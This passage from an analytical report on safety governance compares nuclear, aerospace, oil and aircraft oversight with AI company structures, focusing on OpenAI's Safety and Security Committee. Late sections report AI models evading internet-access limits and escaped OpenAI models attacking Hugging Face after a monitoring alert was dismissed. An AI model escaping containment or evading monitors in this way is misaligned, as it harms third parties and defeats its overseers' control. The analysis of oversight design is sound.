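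A low number of refusals would be hard to interpret. Operators may abandon bad proposals early because they know ONR will object, or ONR may be too ready to accept what operators send. Researchers could find out by comparing the first draft of each Category 1 and 2 proposal with the change the operator finally made. ONR and the operators should have most of those documents.

The industry also helps set the standard. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum publishes guidance, most recently *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), and ONR belongs to the working group that maintains it. ONR tells its inspectors to treat arrangements that match this guidance as good enough for the licence condition. This makes the rules practical, because they come from people who have carried out reorganizations. It could also make inspectors slow to notice a weakness that the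 whole industry shares.

### Other countries

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), raised concerns similar to Britain's in its 18th report, *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (2003). The report describes how change can threaten safety by affecting individuals as well as the organization. People who expect to lose their jobs may leave early or find it hard to concentrate, even if the new structure is a good one.

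The Nuclear Energy Agency, which serves a group of mostly rich countries, held a workshop on regulating organizational changes in 2001. NEA's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* then set out what regulators might reasonably expect operators to do. The IAEA's international safety standards now require operators to analyse organizational changes that might affect safety before making them. Each country still decides whether its regulator can refuse a change.

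Rules in the United States are narrower and concentrate on quality assurance, the work of checking that people design, build and run a plant as they are supposed to. Criterion I of Appendix B to Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations requires that the people who do this work have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that someone has carried them out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety, and must have direct access to the managers they need.

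Criterion I lets an operator choose any structure that gives the staff sufficient freedom. Unlike the banking rules, it does not specify the job title of the person they report to. This allows for differences between companies, but it leaves plenty of room to argue about what "sufficient" means.

A second rule, section 50.54(a), covers changes to an operator's quality assurance programme, which the operator sets out in a description that the NRC has accepted. The operator can make a change without prior approval if it does not reduce the commitments in that description, and then reports it in a periodic update. A change that reduces them needs the NRC's approval first, although the rule treats it as accepted if the NRC does not respond within 60 days.

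In 1999, the year Britain introduced LC36, the NRC made its own rule more flexible. It listed several kinds of change that would not count as reductions, including reorganizations that left quality assurance staff with the authority and independence they needed. The operator first judges whether a reorganization meets that condition, and the NRC might not examine the judgment until afterwards. An operator could therefore move its quality assurance department under a different executive without permission if it concluded that the department would remain independent enough.

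The American rules also leave out much of what LC36 covers. A plant could lose a third of its design engineers without changing its quality assurance programme. Other NRC rules set minimum numbers of control room operators and qualifications for some posts, but they do not create a general duty to justify a reorganization.

Both provisions may have changed recently. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, by November 2026. Anyone who wants to copy Criterion I or section 50.54(a) for another industry should check whether the revision changed the wording or ended the NRC's advance review of reductions.

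### Davis-Besse: the reviewers who missed the corrosion

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant rapidly and the plant would have had to depend on its emergency systems.

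The plant had the structures the rules called for: a quality assurance department, a committee of managers who reviewed safety questions at the station, and a company review board that included outside experts. None of them stopped the corrosion, which had gone on for years. Rust had been clogging the filters of radiation monitors inside the reactor building since 1999, and staff had to change the filters far more often than usual. After a shutdown in 2000, the plant's quality auditors praised the effort to clean acid deposits off the lid, although the cleaning had left some in place.

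The reviewers failed mainly because they relied too heavily on what the engineers told them and did not treat the rust, the clogged filters and the deposits as signs of one problem. An investigation by the owner, FirstEnergy, found that managers had put production first and done only the minimum that the regulations required. Reviewers who work for such managers may come to accept the same standard, even if they report to someone senior.

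The NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002 after the company argued that waiting was safe. The NRC's own review later criticized both the agency and the company for failing to act on what they knew.

LC36 would probably not have prevented the corrosion at Davis-Besse, because no reorganization caused it. The case shows that keeping a safety function's structure intact does not ensure that the function works. Even if an operator had kept every post filled and every reporting line in place through a merger, the plant's review bodies would still have missed the hole.

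### Millstone: layoffs and imposed oversight

At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, employees had complained for years that managers ignored or punished people who raised safety concerns. The best known was George Galatis, an engineer who objected to the way the plant moved hot fuel into a storage pool during refuelling. In January 1996 the owner, Northeast Utilities, laid off about 100 people from its nuclear operations, including employees who had raised concerns.

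A layoff makes it easy for a company to remove a critic, because it can cite a staff ranking or a smaller budget instead of accusing that person of anything. But some people who raise concerns will lose their jobs in any large layoff, so a critic's layoff doesn't prove retaliation. An investigator would need to find out who ranked the staff and whether the critics' scores fell after they spoke up.

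LC36 might not have helped the Millstone employees much either. It would have required the owner to show that the plant could spare the posts. An owner can assess posts and skills well and still overlook that the people leaving are the ones most willing to object.

By the end of March 1996 all three Millstone reactors had shut down, and the NRC used the shutdown to impose outside oversight. In August it ordered the company to hire an independent team to verify that the company had corrected the plant's problems. In October it ordered the company to hire a second outside group to oversee how managers treated employees who raised concerns. The company paid for both, but the NRC had to approve the reviewers it chose.

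The company had a strong reason to cooperate, because it was losing money every day and could not restart a reactor without the NRC's permission. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never ran again. The NRC ended its order on employee concerns in 1999, once it was satisfied with the company's progress.

Millstone is good evidence that a regulator can rebuild a safety function from outside, though it may do so late. Employees had been complaining since well before the layoffs, and the NRC later acknowledged failings in how it had handled their complaints. Few regulators of other industries could keep a company's main product off the market for two years while waiting for its managers' conduct to improve.

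### The Diablo Canyon committee

The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee provides permanent outside oversight of California's last operating nuclear plant. It came out of a 1988 settlement between the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and state officials. The main dispute was over how much customers should pay for a plant that had cost far more than planned. The state agreed to tie PG&E's income to the electricity the plant produced. This gave the company an incentive to keep the reactors running, which made an independent committee a sensible precaution.

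The committee has three members with expertise in nuclear power. The governor, the state's attorney general and the chair of the California Energy Commission each appoint one member, for staggered three-year terms. PG&E cannot dismiss them. Electricity customers fund the committee through the rates that PG&E charges, under the supervision of the California Public Utilities Commission.

The committee's members and consultants visit the plant, question its staff and read its internal records. They hold public meetings and publish an annual report with recommendations, to which PG&E responds. But they can't order the company to do anything. Under federal law the NRC has sole authority over radiation safety at nuclear plants, so California could hardly have given the committee a veto.

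On the six tests, the committee does very well on independence and information but badly on the power to stop a decision. Because it is outside the company, it can monitor PG&E's own safety department but cannot replace it. If PG&E cut that department, the committee could publicly ask why, and the company would have to answer.

PG&E was in bankruptcy from 2001 to 2004, after the California electricity crisis, and from 2019 to 2020, because of claims from wildfires its equipment had started. The committee kept working through both. A company in this kind of bankruptcy keeps operating while it negotiates with its creditors, and it still has to obey state law and its regulators. It can ask the court to release it from some contracts, but by 2001 the committee was based on orders of the Public Utilities Commission as well as on the original settlement.

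The bankruptcies were not a very hard test, however, because PG&E's creditors would have gained almost nothing by closing the committee. It costs little compared with the plant, and customers pay for it. Creditors would have more to gain from cutting a safety department with hundreds of employees paid from the company's own budget.

It is also hard to tell whether the committee has made Diablo Canyon safer, because the NRC inspects the plant too and there is no closely comparable plant from which to judge what would have happened without the committee. The committee outlasted the pricing deal that created it because the Public Utilities Commission chose to keep it when California changed its electricity market in the late 1990s. When state legislators decided in 2022 to let the plant run until 2030 instead of closing in 2025, they also kept the committee.

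## Does an independent reporting line protect safety staff?

PG&E cannot dismiss the members of Diablo Canyon's safety committee because it doesn't employ them. A company's own safety staff cannot have that kind of independence, so companies usually give them a reporting line that bypasses the managers whose work they check.

### The parts of a reporting line

An organization chart shows a reporting line as a single stroke, but the line combines several powers that different people can hold.

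| Power | How a manager could use it after an unwelcome finding |
|---|---|
| Assigning work | Move the best tester to another project |
| Setting the budget | Leave too little money for the next round of tests |
| Setting pay | Give a poor rating for being hard to work with |
| Appointing | Choose a successor who is unlikely to object |
| Dismissing | Add the critic to the next round of layoffs |
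| Hearing appeals | Settle a dispute about the manager's own decision |

Suppose an AI company's head of safety reports to the head of research but also meets the board alone every quarter. The safety team's $24 million budget pays for 12 kinds of test on each new model. In March the head of safety tells the directors that a model has failed one of the tests, and they delay its release by two months. To offset the cost of the delay, the head of research cuts the safety budget to $16 million, which pays for only eight tests. In June the head of safety reports that the next model has passed every test the team ran. This is true, but the directors won't hear about any danger that only the four missing tests could have found.

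The head of safety could complain to the board about a cut to the safety budget. But directors hear complaints about money from every department, and the head of research, who sets the head of safety's bonus, would probably learn of this one. Direct access to the board therefore gives safety staff little protection when the manager they scrutinize controls their budget. The board could approve the safety budget itself, or at least require each safety report to list the tests the team did not run.

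### The case for independence

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Safety staff attended the crucial meetings, which they had not done before Challenger's last flight, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were passive and did not pass on some engineers' doubts. The shuttle program paid for the safety staff who checked it, and they could not do detailed analysis of their own. In a disagreement, the program's engineers almost always had more information than they did.

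In its August 2003 report, the Board recommended a separate technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's engineering standards and be the only body allowed to grant exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The Board drew partly on SUBSAFE, a safety program that the US Navy began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Under SUBSAFE, a manager who is building or repairing a submarine cannot waive a technical requirement unless a separate engineering authority agrees. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat in the half-century before the program. It has lost one since, the Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The Navy also tightened its testing, materials and record-keeping, so it is unclear how much the separate authority contributed to the improvement.

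Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who has written books on several industrial disasters, argued in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that a company's structure shapes its culture. He wants the safety specialists at each site to answer to a central function whose head reports to the chief executive, so that a local manager who is behind schedule doesn't decide their careers. One of his main examples is BP before 2010. But Hopkins relies heavily on disasters and gives much less attention to decentralized companies that never had one. Studies of bank risk officers give his view some support, although the banks chose their own reporting lines.

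David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI's safety team, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants by using layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

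Robinson also said that after the Hugging Face incident, a model in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI had designed its monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but the system only alerted staff. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving its live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture, not a missing rule. His remedy was redundancy, not a new reporting line. But reporting lines affect how well redundancy works. A second review adds less protection if both reviewers answer to the same manager, because the same deadline can put pressure on both.

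### The case for integration

The best argument for putting safety staff among developers is that they can influence a model early. Months before anyone tests a finished model, developers choose its training data, the behavior they will reward and the tools it can use. A separate team that first sees the model three weeks before launch can ask for a delay, but by then those choices are expensive to change. A safety researcher in the developers' group can question a reward the day somebody proposes it.

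Integrated staff also find it easier to keep their technical knowledge up to date. Training methods change quickly, and people who have recently trained a model are more likely to know how a model might cheat on a test. Integrated staff also hear things that nobody would put in a report, such as an engineer's suspicion that a result is too good to be true. Developers may be less open with someone whose job is to inspect them.

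Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers, shows what integration can achieve. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it, and it later became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A separate compliance department probably would not have developed it. But the method also made the products better, so nobody had to choose between safety and sales, which is when independence matters most.

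Companies can decide where safety staff work separately from who they report to. A safety researcher can sit with developers every day while an executive outside research sets their pay and budget. Companies often treat the two as a single decision, as OpenAI seemed to do when it merged safety with research.

### Woods's four criteria

David Woods, who studies how people manage complex and risky systems, advised the Columbia board. Congressional staff later asked him how NASA should design a safety organization. He answered in *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) that such an organization should be independent, involved, informed and informative.

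Woods calls a safety organization independent if it can challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk. It is involved if it takes part in everyday decisions, such as whether to grant an exception to a standard or whether an odd event counts as an anomaly. It is informed if it actively finds out how people do the work in practice, and informative if it uses that knowledge to show managers where to spend money on safety.

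Woods acknowledges that these criteria conflict. If safety staff keep questioning managers' plans, managers may stop inviting them to the meetings where those plans are made. He describes the usual result as "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff pour cold water on production by raising doubts, but have little to offer when managers ask how to fix the problem without missing their targets.

People who argue for independence often focus on access to the top, but Woods warns that a voice at the top can leave safety staff cut off from operations and compiling statistics that don't matter. Supporters of integration address involvement and information better, but they tend not to explain how a team inside the research division could challenge the division's head. Woods proposes that the safety organization's leaders be chosen and held accountable outside the normal chain of command. He would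 also fund the organization separately, because companies need safety spending most when they can least afford it.

He argues that the safety organization should also have money to help other departments. At an AI company, the safety team might pay for the computing time a product team needs to retrain a faulty model, which would make the safety team more welcome than if it could only ask for a delay.

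Woods's criteria are useful questions to ask, but he based them on his study of accidents and decision-making, not on a comparison of companies that meet them with companies that don't. NASA and BP later tried structures with many of these features.

### NASA's technical authority

When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, NASA had its independent technical authority. The chief engineer at headquarters held it and delegated parts of it by written warrant to senior engineers across the agency. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who modeled the new system that year, warned that it could weaken even after a good start, because success makes people complacent.

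Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005 and restructured the authority within about a year. He replaced the warrants with a system that ran through the directors of NASA's field centers and their engineering departments, and safety staff had a parallel reporting line. Program managers answered to a different part of headquarters, so they still couldn't set the pay of the engineers who checked their work, or dismiss them.

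By Woods's criteria, the change probably improved involvement, because the authority now belonged to the departments where engineers did their daily work. It may have reduced independence somewhat, because center directors want programs to bring them work and so have a reason to stay on good terms with program managers.

A serious test came in June 2006, at the review before the shuttle's second flight after the Columbia disaster. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned some foam on the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would put more pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew could shelter there, and they did not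 appeal. The shuttle launched on July 4 and returned safely.

The safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, since a risky flight usually succeeds. But the reporting line did bring the objections to the person making the decision, who had to answer them and take public responsibility. The objections did not stop the launch, so the two men had more authority than advisers but no veto. Neither seems to have suffered for objecting. Scolese became NASA's top civil servant the year after the launch and later its acting administrator, and O'Connor kept his job until he retired in 2011.

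The technical authority outlasted the shuttle, which NASA retired in 2011, because Griffin's version applied to all of the agency's space flight programs. The 2021 edition of NASA's management rules still requires it, along with funding independent of the programs, which addresses the Columbia board's main complaint.

Staff losses are a more recent concern. Nearly 4,000 of NASA's roughly 18,000 employees accepted offers to leave in 2025. There appears to be no public count of how many held technical authority or advised those who did, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining staff can still check the programs properly.

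### BP's safety organization

BP had set up a central safety and operations function after the Texas City explosion, but its business units kept much of their freedom. Shortly before the Deepwater Horizon oil well blowout killed 11 people in April 2010, BP also changed its reporting lines so that drilling engineers in the Gulf of Mexico no longer worked for the managers in charge of operations. The chief counsel to the presidential commission on the spill found that this reorganization had left people confused about their roles. Greater independence may improve safety in the long run, but a company can still introduce it badly.

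In September 2010 BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a stronger organization called Safety and Operational Risk. Its head, Mark Bly, reported to Dudley and joined the executive team. Its specialists worked inside the operating units but answered to Bly's organization instead of the local managers, and they could intervene if they thought an operation was unsafe. For the last three months of that year, BP based employees' performance bonuses only on safety.

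This arrangement came close to what Hopkins and Woods recommended. It combined daily involvement with a separate chain of command, so it is a better model for an AI company than a safety team in a distant office.

BP's safety organization kept its seat on the executive team for almost ten years. In 2020 a new chief executive, Bernard Looney, broke up BP's main divisions as part of a plan to move away from oil and gas, and announced about 10,000 job cuts. His new leadership team had no executive whose main job was safety and operational risk. Much of the work appears to have moved into a health, safety, environment and carbon group under the executive who ran production and operations. BP continued to audit safety, but the specialists lost their separate route to the chief executive.

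BP's own figures do not show an obvious decline in safety afterwards. It reported less than half as many serious leaks and similar events in 2023 as in 2019, but it also sold refineries, chemical plants and oil fields in those years, so there were fewer places where a leak could happen. Two workers died in a fire at a refinery it ran in Ohio in September 2022, but the timing alone does not connect the fire to the reorganization. As with the Amoco merger, any damage could take years to appear.

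NASA's reporting line survived better than BP's, although a single leader could change either one. NASA had written its line into rules that covered every program, so ending one program did not remove the line. BP's line depended more on an executive post, and Looney could leave that post out when he redesigned the company.

### Schuett's proposals for AI companies

In Jonas Schuett's version of the three lines of defence, research and product managers are in the first line. He wants a chief risk officer to lead the second and report to both the chief executive and a board risk committee. Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid giving second-line work to the technical safety team, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. By this standard, a company with a large and excellent team of safety researchers could still lack a second line.

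Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explained that the chief risk officer, in the second line, tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit, the third line, tells it how far to trust that report. Auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, because the people who train a model also run many of the tests during development and have a reason to play down bad news. They could also check whether the company follows its published safety policy, and take reports from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

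In the example at the start of this section, an auditor who compared the March and June tests would notice that four were missing. If the board set the auditor's budget, the head of research could not prevent this by cutting it.

Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Audits could also delay releases by weeks or months. The evidence that they reduce risk is thin. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. That is encouraging, but the survey measured perceived risk, not actual risk.

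No leading AI developer appears to have announced adopting the whole scheme. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, already have internal auditors, but when Schuett examined these teams in 2022, he thought they often neglected the harm AI could do to society. In his later paper, he found no public evidence that the leading developers had appointed a chief risk officer or set up an internal audit function for this work. They may have done so without publicizing it.

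Anthropic has adopted something like part of the third line, internal audit. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team is responsible for showing how the company's own methods for controlling its models could fail. This internal challenge is valuable, but the team is part of Anthropic's research organization, whereas an internal audit function would report to the board.

OpenAI's planned share listing could bring it closer to having the internal audit function Schuett proposes, because the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, although Nasdaq does not. The auditors would probably begin with financial controls, and the board would have to extend their work to dangerous models.

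The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a model arrangement for managing severe risks that closely resembles the three lines. One executive owns the risks and can also run research or product development. A second executive supports and monitors the risk work and cannot run either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta declined. Under the model arrangement, OpenAI's Vice President of Research and Safety could not fill the monitoring role. OpenAI could give that role to someone else or, because the code allows other arrangements, try to show that a different structure works as well.

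## Can a board committee protect safety work?

When chief executive Bernard Looney reorganized BP in 2020, the company's safety specialists lost their direct line to him. The board kept its own safety committee, under a new name. A chief executive can reorganize almost all of a company's staff but not its board, which has the power to dismiss the chief executive.

A board committee on safety can require managers to report to it at fixed intervals and can question safety staff without their bosses in the room. A manager who wants to end this oversight has to persuade the board. Some committees can also block a product launch, which most heads of safety cannot do.

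But directors do this work part-time. According to surveys by the US National Association of Corporate Directors, a typical director works roughly 250 hours a year, or about six working weeks, and spends only part of that on committee business. Between meetings, committee members mostly know what managers have chosen to tell them. Many committees also have no staff and no say over the safety budget. The imaginary head of research in the previous section could have cut the money for safety tests without asking a committee. Bank risk committees have similar limits, which may help explain why the Cleveland Fed's economists found no detectable effect on risk when American law began to require such committees.

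### The duty to oversee safety

Boeing and OpenAI are registered in Delaware, so that state's courts decide what their directors must do. In the 1996 Caremark case, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board, especially about whether the company is obeying the law. Shareholders who sued under this rule nearly always lost.

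*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders a better chance when suing directors over safety failures. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, makes only ice cream. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder used a legal right to inspect company records and found that managers had received several warnings about contamination, while the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety.

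A lower court dismissed the shareholder's claim because Blue Bell had safety manuals, government inspectors visited its factories, and managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold only food, and noted that Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for it, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report bad news. Following food regulations in the factories did not mean that the directors were overseeing safety. The court decided only that the case could go ahead, and the defendants later settled for $60 million.

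The decision gives directors a personal reason to hear from safety staff. It also makes board minutes important, because shareholders can cite minutes that don't mention a danger as evidence that nobody was monitoring it.

However, directors only have to make a good-faith effort. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. SolarWinds had made two board committees responsible for cybersecurity. According to the shareholders, neither had reported to the full board on it for more than two years. The judge considered this poor oversight but not bad faith, so a committee that does very little may still protect directors in court.

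No Delaware court appears to have applied *Marchand* to an AI developer. The duty is strongest where a law already covers the danger, as with food and aircraft, because judges are reluctant to punish directors for misjudging an ordinary business risk. As governments pass more laws on AI safety, shareholders should find it easier to bring such a case.

### Boeing's safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 the Court of Chancery followed *Marchand* and let the main part of the case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the shareholders' allegations are true. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee dealt mostly with financial risks, and that managers had no standing instruction to tell the directors about safety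 problems. They also alleged that the directors first discussed the October crash together more than three weeks later, in an optional phone call.

The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. It never went to trial, so no court decided whether a safety committee would have led Boeing to change the aircraft's design.

Boeing had already made many of the changes that the ruling implied it needed. In 2019 its board created an Aerospace Safety Committee. The company's engineers, who had mainly reported to the heads of business units, were moved under the chief engineer, Greg Hyslop. A new safety organization reported to both Hyslop and the board's committee. Engineers would depend less on managers responsible for delivering aircraft, and the head of safety could go to the directors.

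In February 2024 an expert panel reported on how well this was working. Congress had ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, to convene the panel after the crashes. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducted over 250 interviews. They found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing's safety procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused staff.

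The panel also looked at the Boeing employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had changed their reporting line to protect them from pressure, but it had not fully moved the powers over their pay and dismissal. The panel agreed that managers now had fewer opportunities to interfere, though it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

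A month before the report came out, a panel covering an unused door had blown off a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have secured the panel, and that workers had not recorded removing it. By then, Boeing's safety committee had existed for more than four years. Directors can't inspect each aircraft, but they can ask how often factory work goes unrecorded and what managers are doing about it.

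Boeing's case shows that a company can have a safety committee, a powerful chief engineer and a direct line between them, and still have employees who don't understand the safety system or have reason to fear using it. Boeing might have done even worse without the committee, so it wasn't necessarily useless.

### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, less than two weeks after news broke that the company had dissolved its Superalignment team. The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of Preparedness, Safety Systems and alignment research. These members knew the work well, but they were reviewing procedures they ran themselves.

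The committee's first review led to a different design, which OpenAI described that September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and he and the other members were all directors from outside the company's management. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman left just as the committee gained more power.

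In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company through special shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about the committee before letting the change go ahead.

| Date | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including Altman, and five technical leaders; a retired general joined in June | Advise the full board |
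| September 2024 | Four outside directors, with Kolter as chair | Delay a release, along with the full board |
| October 2025 | The chair can no longer be a director of the company | Approve the company's actions on safety; require safeguards or halt a release |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | No announced change |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places OpenAI's safety committee in the OpenAI Foundation, outside the company it oversees. The Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but can attend every meeting of the company's board and board committees. The chair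 also receives the information the company's directors regularly get and anything else they see about AI safety.

Formally, the SSC is in a stronger position than NASA's chief engineer was in 2006, when the agency's administrator overruled him, because Altman cannot overrule the SSC. OpenAI's safety teams now work for an executive who runs research, but this matters less when a committee outside management holds a veto, provided that the teams' findings reach the committee intact.

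Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (Fortune, 2025). If so, they mainly made those powers more durable, because OpenAI had promised two state governments that the committee would keep them. But the California agreement requires the Foundation only to notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, not to get permission.

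It is also unclear how far the approval right extends, because OpenAI has not published the contract that creates it. "Actions relating to safety and security" could cover a decision to merge the safety teams with research, or it could mean little more than model launches. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told the Associated Press in a story published by SecurityWeek that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, or could be just words on paper.

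### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for more data before many other releases, which in some cases also delayed the model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and counts it as a sign that OpenAI is complying with that part of the agreement.

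Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. This could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. To tell which, an outsider would need to know which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether the company had announced a launch date, but none of those details is public. A two-month delay just before a rival's launch would show independence, which a routine two-day wait for a missing test result would not.

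The requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. If managers expect questions about a missing test, they have a reason to run it before the committee meets. The committee could then influence many launches without stopping any, although outsiders would struggle to see that influence.

The committee's power to halt a release may also be missing from the instructions that OpenAI's staff use. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the company's Preparedness Framework, which dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, mentioned neither the committee's place in the Foundation nor its power to require safeguards. OpenAI had promised an update the month before. The committee still has this power, but an employee who consulted only the framework might not realize that the committee can stop a model that has passed all the company's own tests.

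### Directors who sit on both boards

The committee answers to the Foundation's board. In the summer of 2026 that board had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two of the nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined in July, and each runs a financial company that buys OpenAI's products. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having business ties to OpenAI or its market.

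The California agreement required the OpenAI Foundation to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board by late October. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

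Christiano can probably judge a technical safety argument as well as anyone at the company, which makes it harder for managers to reassure the committee with a vague answer. He also advises the US government's center for testing advanced AI, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but he still isn't a full-time overseer of OpenAI.

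*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, called the appointment the "bare minimum" because only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the company's board. Still, OpenAI met the deadline about six weeks early and chose a candidate known for taking catastrophic risks seriously. It could have met the requirement with someone who knew little about AI.

The vote counts are more worrying than the choice of person. The nine directors who sit on both boards can outvote Kolter and Christiano on who joins the committee and what it may do. If the other members named in September 2024 still serve, directors of the company also hold three of the committee's five seats. The company's charter requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety questions, and the Foundation's directors owe their duty to the same mission. But directors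 who have just discussed a share listing may find it hard to ignore the listing when they turn to safety, even if they try.

Some overlap could help, because a director of the company hears about product plans and computing budgets long before a launch and may spot a safety problem that a Foundation-only director would learn of later. But the chair's right to attend the company's meetings provides much of the same knowledge without the conflict, so it isn't obvious why nine of the 11 need to hold both posts.

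### What did the committee know about the Hugging Face attack?

The committee faced its first serious public test in July 2026, nine months after the restructuring agreements, when OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face.

The committee could not have stopped the attack while it was happening, because OpenAI didn't know about it. The company learned a week after the breach that its models were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings matters more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Not For Private Gain, writing after OpenAI published its technical report, could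 not tell whether the committee had heard about this or about earlier failures to contain the models.

Because directors are part-time and can't fairly be expected to judge alerts as they come in, they can decide in advance which events staff must report to them, how quickly, and when staff must stop a test before investigating. Drug companies already follow a rule like this for serious side effects. There is no public sign that OpenAI's committee had set a similar rule by June. Delaware's judges criticized the lack of such a rule at both Blue Bell and Boeing, so a shareholder who sued over the attack would probably ask about it early.

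A check before release could also have missed one of the models involved in the attack, a research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026). The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have asked how the company contained its prototypes. But the work that OpenAI has described most clearly is the review of models before launch. To catch such dangers, a committee needs to review the most capable models inside the company on a regular schedule, whether or not the company plans to sell them.

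After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee was overseeing the company's review and that managers were briefing it regularly on new restrictions in the research systems, which slowed some work. Using a board committee this way is sensible because the people whose decisions are under review should not control the review. But the committee's role is awkward, since a full account would have to cover what its own members had asked about containment before July. Outside investigators did not examine that earlier period. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the week from July 7 to July 13, which left out the June alert.

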